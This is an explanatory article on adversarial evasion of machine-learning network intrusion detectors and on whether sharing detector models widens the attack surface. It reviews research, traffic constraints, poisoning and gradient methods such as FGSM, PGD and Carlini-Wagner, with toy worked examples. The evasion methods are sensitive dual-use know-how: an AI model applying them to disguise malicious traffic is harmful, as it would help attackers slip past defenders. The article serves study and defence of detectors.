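# Adversarial examples against machine-learning intrusion detectors, and whether sharing models widens the attack surface

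## How a learned intrusion detector works, and what sharing one means

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Traditional systems use handwritten rules. Many newer ones learn theirs from recorded traffic, much as a spam filter learns from old mail. A learned detector may catch attacks for which nobody has written a rule yet, but an attacker can alter malicious traffic until the detector classifies it as benign. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example, and they use "evasion" to mean getting malicious traffic past a running detector.

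Organisations that run these detectors have reason to share them, because each sees few attacks on its own. But a copy of a detector makes it easier to compute traffic that evades it, and copies can leak. How much this matters depends on the detector's input, how many false alarms its operators can tolerate, and exactly what the organisations share.

### From packets to an alert

When someone visits a web page, the browser and the server exchange a few packets to open a connection, the browser sends a request, the server answers, and the two sides close the connection. A monitoring program on the network summarises this exchange in a one-line flow record, which lists the protocol, how long the connection lasted, and how many packets and bytes went each way. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes how one such program, CICFlowMeter, produces these records.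 The sender of the first packet counts as the source. The program measures each direction separately and computes more than 80 numbers, including the average packet size and the longest pause between packets. A flow over TCP, the protocol under most web traffic, ends when the machines close the connection. UDP has no formal close, so the program ends those flows after a timeout, for instance 600 seconds.

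A small example from *Sharing Machine Learning Models as Indicators of Compromise for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2021), by Davy Preuveneers and Wouter Joosen of KU Leuven, shows the remaining steps. Preuveneers and Joosen ran recorded traffic through Zeek, an open-source network monitor, and took its log of connections. They removed the IP addresses, the connection's identifier and a field describing the history of its state, then turned the remaining words, such as protocol names, into numbers. Each connection became a list of 13 numbers, called the feature vector, which is the only input the model receives. The model therefore can't distinguish between two connections with the same 13 numbers, even if only one carries an attack.

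The model uses the feature vector to compute a score, for example an estimated probability that the flow is malicious. The operator sets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a flow that scores 0.93 raises an alert and a flow that scores 0.78 does not. Some models are simple enough for a person to read. The smallest one that Preuveneers and Joosen trained was a decision tree with at most two comparisons in a row. It used only two of the 13 numbers: the bytes of content sent by the responding machine and the packets sent by the machine that opened the connection. It classified almost every flow correctly on one day's traffic, which contained two kinds of distributed denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic from many machines at once).

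### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and signatures

That decision tree is a supervised classifier. Its training data contained labeled flows of both attack and normal traffic, and the training procedure searched for a boundary between the two. Such classifiers tend to do well on attacks that resemble their training examples but may do badly on others.

An anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and flags whatever differs from it. PAYL, an early example, models the bytes inside normal packets. Another example is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress a feature vector into fewer numbers and rebuild the original from them. After training on normal traffic, it rebuilds normal flows well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score.

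In principle, this approach can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also raises false alarms, since plenty of unusual traffic is harmless. Preuveneers and Joosen also trained a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal examples, and it flagged 202,272 harmless flows, roughly 17.6% of all the harmless flows in their test data. Their autoencoders did no better than random guessing on the 13 Zeek fields and became useful only with 77 features from CICFlowMeter, so the choice of features can matter as much as the choice of model.

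Signature rules involve no learning. Preuveneers and Joosen give the example of a rule for Suricata, an open-source detection engine, that raises an alert whenever a packet from one listed address enters the internal network. Anyone can read the rule and see why it raised an alert, but an attacker can evade it by moving to another address. The listed address is an indicator of compromise, a shareable fact about an attack. Such indicators become outdated as attackers change machines or owners clean up infected ones.

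### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Recall is the share of malicious flows that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that it flags. Researchers usually report evasion as an attack success rate, which is the share of altered malicious inputs that the detector classes as benign. If a detector flags 990 of 1,000 malicious flows, but only 400 of the same 1,000 after an attacker alters them, the attack success rate is 60%. One percentage point of that may not be due to the alteration, because the detector missed 10 of the flows before they were altered.

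None of these rates gives the probability that an alert is real, which is what the person reading the alerts wants to know. This quantity, called precision, also depends on how common attacks are. Imagine a network with 1,000,000 flows, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It flags 99 of the malicious flows. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 flows. Of some 1,099 alerts, 99 are real, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result, with I for intrusion and A for alert:

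P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

= 0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If the detector raised a false alarm on one in a thousand harmless records, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if it never missed an attack. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions instead of measuring it, so the exact percentages are illustrative. But wherever attacks are rare, false alarms limit a detector far more than missed attacks do.

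In the million-flow example, increasing recall from 99% to 100% adds one true alert, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% raises precision from 9% to about 50%. The need to keep false positives low also limits what a defender can do about evasion. Lowering the alert threshold would catch some disguised attacks, but if the false-positive rate rises to 1%, analysts get about 10,000 false alerts for at most 100 real ones.

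### The public datasets and their staged traffic

Privacy concerns keep most organisations from publishing their own traffic, so researchers mostly work with traffic generated for research. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is among the best-known datasets of this kind. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built it on Amazon's cloud with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals-intelligence agency. Fifty machines attacked a simulated organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers. Software generated the harmless background traffic from statistical profiles of real users, and the team ran the attacks on a schedule. On 21 February 2018, for instance, machines at ten addresses flooded one server from 14:05 to 15:05. The team then labelled each flow using the schedule and the addresses involved.

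NF-UQ-NIDS, from the University of Queensland, combines four older datasets, including CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Its makers converted all four to NetFlow, a common format for flow records, so that every flow has the same features. The university's page *NetFlow v3 Datasets* lists 11,994,893 flows in the first version, of which 23.23% are attacks. Version 2 has 75,987,976 flows, of which 66.88% are attacks. Both shares are far higher than the 0.01% on the imaginary network above.

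The page also shows how much a flow depends on the tool that records it. The same packets from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 became about 8.4 million flows in the first NetFlow conversion, 18.9 million in the second and 20.1 million in the third. The number of brute-force (password-guessing) flows fell from 287,597 to 120,912, then rose to 575,194.

The main weakness of these datasets is that their traffic is staged. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a survey, criticises CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and its predecessor for labelling errors and an unrealistic separation in time between attacks and harmless traffic. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) is a case study of the errors in both datasets. Researchers still use the data. *ST-GAT* (2026), which proposes a new detector, calls the 2018 dataset more realistic than earlier ones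 but notes wrong labels and faults that CICFlowMeter introduced. Recordings of real traffic exist, but nobody knows for certain which flows in them were attacks.

A model trained on staged data can learn a shortcut. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe a dataset in which most attacks come from one region of the network, so the model learns to recognise a range of addresses instead of an attack. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in every one.

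Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, found a shortcut of this kind in one of the Queensland datasets. Its attacks and normal traffic came from different machines, so a counter in each packet that reflects the sender's operating system and distance could reveal which was which. Removing that counter alone did not help. The model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision, stayed near 0.997 on the network it was trained on and was only 0.05 on another. Removing nine suspect features in all raised F1 on the other network to 0.81 and hardly changed it on the original one.

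Even then, the false-positive rate of Atif and Ali's better model rose from about 0.6% on its home network to 27% on the other network, and a fine-tuned language model's rose from 0.8% to 78%. They tested on equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, where the better model's precision was 76%. With the same recall and false-positive rate on the million-flow network, only about 87 of its 275,000 alerts would be real. Attack success rates from staged datasets call for similar caution, because a model that relies on a shortcut may be easier or harder to fool than one that has learned something about attacks.

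### What the attacker knows, and what sharing gives away

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system they attack. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data, the model's architecture and the settings its developers used for training. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers learned in training, also called weights). NIST singles out knowledge of the feature representation as important in cybersecurity, where a separate program computes the features before the model receives any input. An attacker who knows only that a target's model uses the 13 Zeek fields is therefore a grey-box attacker.

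NIST released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, and still classifies attacks by what the attacker knows.

The 2025 definition of white-box requires more knowledge than an attacker needs to evade a detector. Someone who has the weights, the feature code and the threshold can work out which flows will pass, even without the training data. For intrusion detection, white-box is best taken to mean knowledge of the whole model, with or without that data.

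Organisations can share a detector, or what it has found, in several ways. The table orders them roughly from least to most exposed.

| Form of sharing | What others receive | What an attacker could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators only | Addresses, domain names, file hashes | Nothing about the model, but a hint of which attacks defenders have noticed |
| Query service | A label or score for each input they submit | Black-box access with answers |
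| Model inside a product | A working detector, usually sealed | Unlimited private testing, and white-box access if someone extracts the model |
| File within a vetted community | Weights, often with feature code and examples | White-box access if one member leaks it or suffers a break-in |
| Weights exchanged in joint training | The current model, again and again | White-box access for a dishonest participant, who can also influence the model |
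| Open publication | Everything the owner posts | White-box access for anyone |

The order is not strict, because a query service open to the whole internet may well expose more than a file shared among five careful banks.

Preuveneers and Joosen built their version of community sharing on MISP, an open-source platform through which organisations already exchange indicators. The owner of a MISP entry chooses whether to share it within one organisation, with the local community, with connected communities, with everyone, or with a named group. They added a template for models that has room for the model file, a description of the input features, and sample code that turns raw traffic into those features. Anyone who receives all three has what a white-box attacker needs. A second template holds recorded traffic that the model misclassified. Their decision tree took up 1,713 bytes and their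 largest model less than half a megabyte, so a leaked model could fit in an email attachment.

Joint training usually takes the form of federated learning, in which participants keep their traffic data on their own systems and send model updates to a server that combines them. This protects the data better than the model, because every participant normally receives the model. Open publication is common in research. Atif and Ali posted their code and reproduction materials, and their datasets are public, so a stranger could train detectors close to theirs without obtaining the originals.

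### Three meanings of "attack surface"

Preuveneers and Joosen write that models shared for security purposes may "increase the attack surface" of the system that uses them. The phrase covers at least three different problems. Their examples include someone stealing the model, an outsider rebuilding it by querying a public interface, and a saboteur adding bad samples to the training data.

Sharing models can give attackers more entry points. A platform for exchanging models is another system to break into, and the model files themselves can be malicious. The MISP template accepts Pickle and Joblib, two formats for storing Python objects, and opening a hostile file in either can run the attacker's code. The template includes a digital signature so that recipients can check where a file came from. Joint training adds another entry point because a participant can send harmful updates. This is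 a form of poisoning, the corruption of the data or updates from which a model learns. NIST notes that poisoning through model updates is most prevalent in federated learning.

Sharing a model can also give an attacker more information. The attacker can study a copy on their own machine, find attack traffic that the copy classifies as benign, and send that traffic to the real network, all without first breaking into the victim's systems. How much the copy helps depends on how well the attacker could have done without it.

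Sharing a model can also increase the number of victims per successful attack. If forty hospitals run the same model with the same threshold, an attack disguised well enough to evade detection at one will probably evade it at the others, however the attacker found the disguise.

The information available to attackers and the number of organizations exposed to the same attack can change independently. A hospital that publishes a detector nobody else uses gives away information without adding potential victims. If forty hospitals buy the same detector, they all become vulnerable to the same disguised attack, even if the vendor keeps the model secret and the hospitals share nothing with each other.

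## What counts as an adversarial example in network traffic

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Someone takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and changes its pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives it another label. In symbols, x is the list of numbers the model receives, g(x) is the label it assigns, and δ is a list of changes, one for each number. Against an intrusion detector, the attacker starts from an x with the label "malicious" and looks for a small δ such that

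g(x + δ) = benign

Researchers usually define "small" by capping the change to any one number, or the total change. This makes sense for photographs, because a picture still shows the same thing if no pixel changes much. With traffic, the cap does little to guarantee that the attack still works. Suppose a model takes the destination port, a number from 0 to 65,535 that tells the receiving machine which service a packet is for, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. A change of only 0.01 moves the packet from port 80, where a web server listens, to port 735, where probably nothing does, and the attack fails. By contrast, waiting an extra minute between two packets may change a timing feature enormously and only delay the attack by that minute.

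An adversarial change to network traffic must keep the attack working, produce packets that obey the protocol, and be one the attacker can make. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* that human perception plays no part in this kind of data, so it doesn't matter whether a person could notice the change. According to elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, the altered traffic has to resemble the original in what the attack does, but its feature values may differ greatly.

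### Feature space and traffic space

A function φ turns packets z into a feature vector x = φ(z). *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) uses this notation to separate two kinds of attack. A feature-space attack changes x directly, while a problem-space attack changes z, which in turn changes x. For networks, the problem space is the set of real packet sequences, also called traffic space.

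Outsiders can change only the traffic. As Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, an attacker would need control of the component that computes the feature vector to edit it directly. Someone with that much control over a detector has simpler ways to evade it.

One might hope to find a suitable x first and then convert it back into packets. But φ generally doesn't run backwards. Many packet sequences produce the same vector, and some vectors correspond to no packets at all. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define the attack as a search over changes to z. If T is a sequence of such changes, the attacker needs

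g(φ(T(z))) = benign

while T satisfies four constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their ideas on malicious Android apps, so the last column of this table translates the constraints into traffic.

| Constraint | What it requires | Altered traffic that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can carry out every change | A plan that needs the victim's server to send shorter replies |
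| Preserved semantics | The result still does its job, according to a chosen set of tests | Password guesses with so much padding that the server rejects them unread |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the result would take it for the real thing | A login session made of 40,000 nearly empty packets |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Ordinary filters, with no learning involved, don't undo the change | Padding that a gateway strips out before the detector sees the packets |

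Plausibility probably matters less for traffic than for apps. A flow that evades detection raises no alert, so an analyst may never look at it unless something else reveals the intrusion.

These constraints make evasion harder, though it may still not be difficult. In the Android experiments, which used about 170,000 apps, Pierazzi and colleagues' program took only minutes on average to produce an app that satisfied the constraints and evaded a leading malware classifier.

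### A flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes

Changing packets to alter one feature usually alters others too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the model receives x + δ + η. They result from meeting the constraints and can help or hurt the attacker.

Take a malicious flow in which the attacker sends 10 packets with 5,000 bytes in total, so the mean packet size is 500. Imagine a very simple detector that computes

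score = 2 + 0.4 × (thousands of bytes) − 0.6 × (mean size in hundreds of bytes)

and raises an alert when the score is above zero. The original flow scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The formula suggests raising the mean to 700.

| Version | Packets | Bytes | Mean size | Score | Can it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Only the mean changed | 10 | 5,000 | 700 | −0.2 | No |
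| 2,000 bytes of padding added | 10 | 7,000 | 700 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Same content in fewer packets | 7 | 5,000 | 714 | −0.3 | Yes |

The second row evades the detector but describes no possible flow, because 10 packets with a mean of 700 bytes must total 7,000 bytes. To actually raise the mean to 700 with 10 packets, the attacker has to send 2,000 more bytes. Those bytes are the side effect η, and here they push the score back up to 0.6, so the detector still raises an alert. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem in NetFlow data, where some features follow arithmetically from others, so changing them separately gives records that no real flow could generate.

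The last row does evade the detector. If the attacker's software can pack the same content into seven fuller packets, the mean rises without any extra bytes. So an impossible feature vector doesn't show that the flow is safe from evasion, because the tester may have missed a change the attacker could actually make.

An altered flow can also be possible but useless as an attack. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, a review of the field, use the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by opening many connections and keeping each alive with an occasional packet. Suppose the server closes any connection after 30 seconds of silence, and the model receives the shortest and longest gap between packets. An altered flow with gaps from 22 to 28 seconds still works. One with gaps from 18 to 32 seconds can exist, but the server closes the connection before the late packet arrives.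 One with a shortest gap of 26 seconds and a longest gap of 24 can't exist. A model might classify all three as benign, but only the first is an attack. The impossible flow lacks what Vitorino and colleagues call validity, and the harmless one lacks what they call coherence.

The attacker's position also limits which features the attacker can change. As elShehaby and Matrawy explain, a client can pad or delay its own packets but has little influence over the size of the server's replies. The client also can't make a flow last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions.

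### Four hard cases

A new source IP address can fool a learned model only if the address affects the model's input. Preuveneers and Joosen's models never received addresses, so a new one leaves x unchanged and does not create an adversarial example. If a model relies on an address range as a shortcut, a new address could change the label it assigns. That would count as an adversarial example, and it would take the attacker very little effort. Changing the destination address does not count, because traffic sent to a different machine no longer attacks the intended one.

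Encrypting the payload, the content of the packets, changes nearly everything that a byte-level detector like PAYL reads, and little in a flow record besides some sizes and timings. If an attacker encrypts to avoid detection and succeeds, the result fits the definition. But a lot of malicious software uses encryption simply because most software does, and then the detector loses its evidence even though nobody was trying to evade it. Because the definition includes the word "deliberately" and the packets could be identical in both cases, adversarial examples are hard to count.

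An attack that the model never saw in training is not an adversarial example, even if the detector misses it, because the attacker hasn't altered anything that the detector would have caught. Apruzzese and colleagues say that writing a completely new malware variant would evade a detector but "defeat the purpose of adversarial attacks", which for them consist of slight modifications. This is hard to reconcile with the view that large changes are allowed so long as the attack still works. If an attacker rewrites enough of an attack, it becomes a new one, but there is no agreement on how much is enough. The detector misses the attack in both cases, but training it on examples of the attack is the obvious remedy when the attack is new and may not work against adversarial examples.

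Slowing down a scan is the clearest case of a large change that still counts as an adversarial example. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 ports on a server in 10 seconds, and the detector has learned to flag machines that open many connections per minute. If the attacker instead tries one port every 10 seconds, the count falls from 1,000 to 6 per minute. The scan now takes almost three hours but returns the same information. Slowing a flood this much would make it fail, because a flood works only when it is fast. A flood at half speed may still take down a weak server, though, so how well a modified attack works is a matter of degree. Anyone who reports a success rate for such attacks therefore has to say how much of the original effect they required.

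### Evasion, poisoning and drift

Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the model, so the attacker needs some way to write to the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this access hard to get. An attacker inside a network can generate misleading traffic and hope that the defender trains on it, but usually can't check whether this happened. Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, are more concerned about poisoning, because detectors need periodic retraining and a few compromised devices could feed malicious traffic into the next round. Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024) note in *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* that an attacker can also use poisoning to prepare for evasion. For example, the attacker might first teach the model that flows with a certain unusual packet size are benign,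 and later give the real attack that packet size.

Drift can occur without an attacker. For example, if a company moves its backups to a cloud service, large uploads at night that used to suggest data theft become routine. A model trained before the move then raises false alarms, and its errors on real attacks may also change.

The usual remedy for drift is retraining on recent traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) reports experiments in which continuous retraining also made evasion attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training data. A flow altered to evade the old model may not evade the retrained one. But retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data, so a defender who retrains often has to care more about where the new data comes from.

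### How many published attacks meet the constraints

Most attacks published by the early 2020s did not respect the constraints on traffic features. Alatwi and Morisset reviewed 61 studies and found that the majority ignored these constraints. The most common method in their sample changes every feature at once. It may add 0.1 to a field that can only be 0 or 1, or mark one flow as using several protocols. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed attacks published up to March 2021. Only five of the 38 entries in their table alter the traffic itself, although many of the others include some check that the changes preserve the attack. Vitorino and colleagues judged that 5 of 26 attack methods could respect a network's constraints. Two of those five come from image recognition and qualify only because they change few features. Vitorino and colleagues expect these two to produce a realistic flow only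 occasionally, by chance.

These reviews draw on much of the same literature, so they are not three independent confirmations. They are also a few years old, and practice has improved since, though unevenly. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a growing use of constraints. It covers universal attacks, which apply one fixed change to many different flows, and found that no earlier attack of this type on intrusion detectors had modelled the exact arithmetic between features. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) still lists neglect of the links between features among the field's main problems. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* explains the problem clearly but did not enforce validity in any of its own five attacks.

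Grini and colleagues measured how much this matters by training a neural network on NSL-KDD, an old but popular dataset, and running seven standard attacks against it. They then discarded every altered vector that broke certain rules: a flow must have exactly one protocol, yes/no fields must be 0 or 1, and the protocol must allow the service and connection flags. For the worst attack method, 80.3% of the vectors were invalid. For most of the attacks, removing the invalid vectors reduced the damage to the classifier, which the researchers call severity, by between 52% and almost 100%.

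This result may overstate or understate what an attacker can do. The published filter doesn't check whether an attack still works, so some of the surviving vectors may be harmless, like the Slowloris flow with the 32-second gap. But Grini and colleagues filtered the output of attacks that didn't take the rules into account. A real attacker would search among valid changes from the start, and might find something like the seven-packet flow above. The experiment is good evidence that many published success rates are inflated, but much weaker evidence that detectors are safe.

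### Attackers who know too much

An evaluation can also be unrealistic about the attacker, even when the traffic is valid. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that researchers often assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector or can test unlimited traffic against it unnoticed. They propose describing an attacker by five "powers": access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to alter either traffic or only feature vectors.

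In their view, the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, can guess some of the features, and has none of the other powers. Guessing is feasible because detectors tend to use similar features, such as duration and bytes sent. Feedback is hard to get because a detector sends its alerts to the defender's staff, so an attacker whose traffic goes through may not know whether it went unnoticed. Repeated attempts also risk setting off other defences. The model sits on a well-protected machine that an infected office computer normally can't reach.

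By this standard, much of the literature studies the wrong attacker. Alatwi and Morisset found that 60% of the studies they reviewed assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy go further and argue, in the words of their title, that evasion attacks on these systems "remain impractical".

Much of this criticism assumes that the attacker has no copy of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues recognise one exception, since an attacker who buys the same commercial detector can test traffic against it freely. A leaked copy of a shared model would be another. It is unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of a detector that one company built and kept to itself, but much more reasonable if the detector is shared. Even with a shared model, however, an attacker cannot send a flow that could not exist on a real network.

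### Whether feature-space tests show the worst case

Researchers have a reasonable defence for testing in feature space. Building real attack traffic takes a lot of work, and *CaFA* (2025) points out that no known technique does it generically across domains, whereas a feature-space test runs on any table of numbers. Alatwi and Morisset criticise the assumption that attackers have full knowledge, but they still think such tests help designers assess a model's robustness. The tests aim to find the model's worst case, on the assumption that real attackers will be less effective.

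A theorem by Pierazzi and colleagues supports part of this. An attack in traffic space exists only if there is an attack in feature space that obeys the rules on feature changes implied by the constraints on real traffic. So if a tester could prove that no allowed change to x evades the detector, no packets would evade it either. The reverse doesn't hold, because a changed x that evades the detector may not correspond to any packets. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites this framework to explain why success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve with real traffic.

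Actual tests rarely meet the theorem's conditions, though. Failing to find an evasive vector doesn't prove that none exists. More importantly, the theorem helps only if the test covers every change that real traffic could produce, and most tests cap the size of the change. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) let their attack alter every feature of a flow, but none by more than half a standard deviation. They call the result "model-space vulnerability" and don't claim that each altered vector corresponds to real traffic.

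A test like this can include impossible flows, such as 10 packets that don't add up, and leave out possible ones. In the slow scan, the number of connections per minute fell by 994. If the standard deviation of that feature were 20, the change would be about 50 standard deviations, a hundred times the largest change that Nassiri and colleagues allowed. A model could score perfectly on their test and still miss a scan spread over three hours.

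## Computing an evasive input when the model is known

Someone with a copy of a detector can calculate how each feature affects the score and work out a change that brings an attack's score below the threshold, rather than guessing which changes will disguise it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls this kind of access "highly unrealistic" for a detector that runs inside someone else's network, but a leaked copy would provide it. The calculation only produces a feature vector, which the attacker still has to turn into packets.

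### A detector with two features

The simplest case is a linear detector, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it receives a flow's packet rate and average packet size, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes

score = 3 × (packet rate) − 2 × (packet size) − 0.5

The detector raises an alert when the score is above zero. A malicious flow with a rate of 0.6 and a size of 0.3 scores 1.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the detector flags it.

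An attacker who knows the weights can work out how to evade the detector. Lowering the rate by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.3, and raising the size by 0.1 reduces it by 0.2. If the attacker lowers the rate and raises the size by the same amount ε, the score falls by 5ε, so the flow passes once ε is just over 0.14. At ε = 0.15, for example, the rate and size are both 0.45 and the score is −0.05.

Now suppose the attack is a flood that stops working if it slows down. The attacker can then change only the packet size, which has to rise by more than 0.35, to above 0.65. If the largest packet the network allows corresponds to 0.6, the score never drops below 0.1, so the attacker can't evade this detector by padding alone.

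Real detectors have many more features, which usually helps the attacker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes add up. If a linear model has n features and the average size of a weight is m, changing every feature by ε can move the score by εmn. With 80 features and an average weight size of 1, changing each feature by only 0.01 can move the score by 0.8, enough to clear the flow above. In their test on images of handwritten 3s and 7s, a change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

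### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so the attacker can't read that effect from a single weight. But for any given input, they can calculate how much a slight change in each feature would change the output. Together, these numbers are called the gradient. Calculating it directly requires the network's weights, which is why having a copy of the network helps the attacker.

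Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once. It starts from a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the model's output disagrees with the true label y. Here y is "malicious", so the attacker wants to increase the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and "sign" turns each number in it into +1, −1 or 0. Every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. For the linear detector, the method again lowers the rate and raises the size. It is exact there because no other change within the cap lowers the score more. For a neural network it is an approximation, since the gradient may change considerably as the input moves.

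Goodfellow and colleagues thought FGSM works because neural networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks were less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. So near-linearity is probably not why FGSM works.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in essentially this form:

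xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any result that breaks the rules to the nearest permitted point. For example, if no feature may change by more than 0.10 and one that started at 0.30 has reached 0.43, the projection moves it back to 0.40.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses were very similar, so they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

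PGD can still fail if the tester sets it up badly. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* found that with small steps it was weaker than FGSM on UNSW-NB15, a staged traffic dataset, and that the gap closed once the step size, α, reached 0.05. Ten steps of 0.002, for instance, can't move a feature by more than 0.02. A detector can thus look robust only because the attack barely changed the input.

### Few changes, or small ones

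FGSM and PGD usually limit the largest change to any one feature. Other attacks keep something else small.

The saliency-map attack, or JSMA, tries to change as few features as possible. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* introduced it in 2015, with a tiny network as an illustration. When one of its two inputs was 1 and the other rose from 0.37 to 0.43, the output jumped from 0.11 to 0.95. The attack looks for features with this kind of leverage. If F(t) is the model's output for the class the attacker wants, here "benign", each feature i gets the score

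S(i) = (effect of i on F(t)) × |total effect of i on the other outputs|

The score S(i) is zero if raising the feature would make "benign" less likely or the other classes more likely in total. The attacker raises the feature with the highest score by a fixed step, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the label changes or the total change reaches a limit. A mirrored formula finds features to lower. With two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, S(i) is the square of the feature's effect on "benign", so the attack picks the feature with the strongest effect. It chooses one step at a time, so it may miss a solution with fewer changes.

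The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), instead looks for the evasive input closest to the original. A review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), gives the quantity it minimises as

‖x − x′‖² + c · f(x′)

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. The second is a penalty in which f(x′) is the amount by which the "malicious" score still exceeds the "benign" one, or zero if it doesn't. The constant c sets the weight given to evasion relative to staying close to the original. On the two-feature detector, c = 0.05 is too low because the best compromise scores about 0.375, which still raises an alert. With c = 0.11, the best compromise reaches the threshold. The attacker tries different values of c and keeps the closest input that evades the detector.

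The three approaches produce different results for the same flow. The change in each row below lowers the score from 0.7 to exactly zero, so a real attacker would go slightly further.

| Attack | What it keeps small | Packet rate | Packet size | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD | Largest change to any feature | −0.140 | +0.140 | 0.198 |
| Saliency map | Number of features changed | −0.233 | No change | 0.233 |
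| Carlini–Wagner | Straight-line distance | −0.162 | +0.108 | 0.194 |

An attacker who can slow down freely but can't pad packets should choose the second row, even though it has the largest distance.

The choice of distance also affects what a reported ε means. *AMDS* (2026), which proposes a layered defence, tested attacks with an ε of 0.02 on data with 77 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. If that limit applies to each feature separately, the straight-line distance can reach 0.02 × √77, or about 0.18. If it applies to the straight-line distance, the maximum is 0.02, about a ninth as far, and PGD succeeded only 16.6% of the time under that limit. The attack settings don't require the altered flows to be possible, so results under either limit are weak evidence about real traffic.

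### Decision trees

These methods don't work on decision trees, because a tree's output doesn't change gradually. For example, a tree might first check whether a flow has more than 50 packets per second. If so, it classifies the flow as malicious when the average packet is smaller than 120 bytes; if not, it does so when the connection lasts more than 300 seconds.

A flow with 80 packets per second, an average size of 90 bytes and a duration of 400 seconds is malicious according to this tree. Raising the rate to 81 packets per second or the average size to 91 bytes doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't move the flow. At the thresholds, the output jumps and has no gradient.

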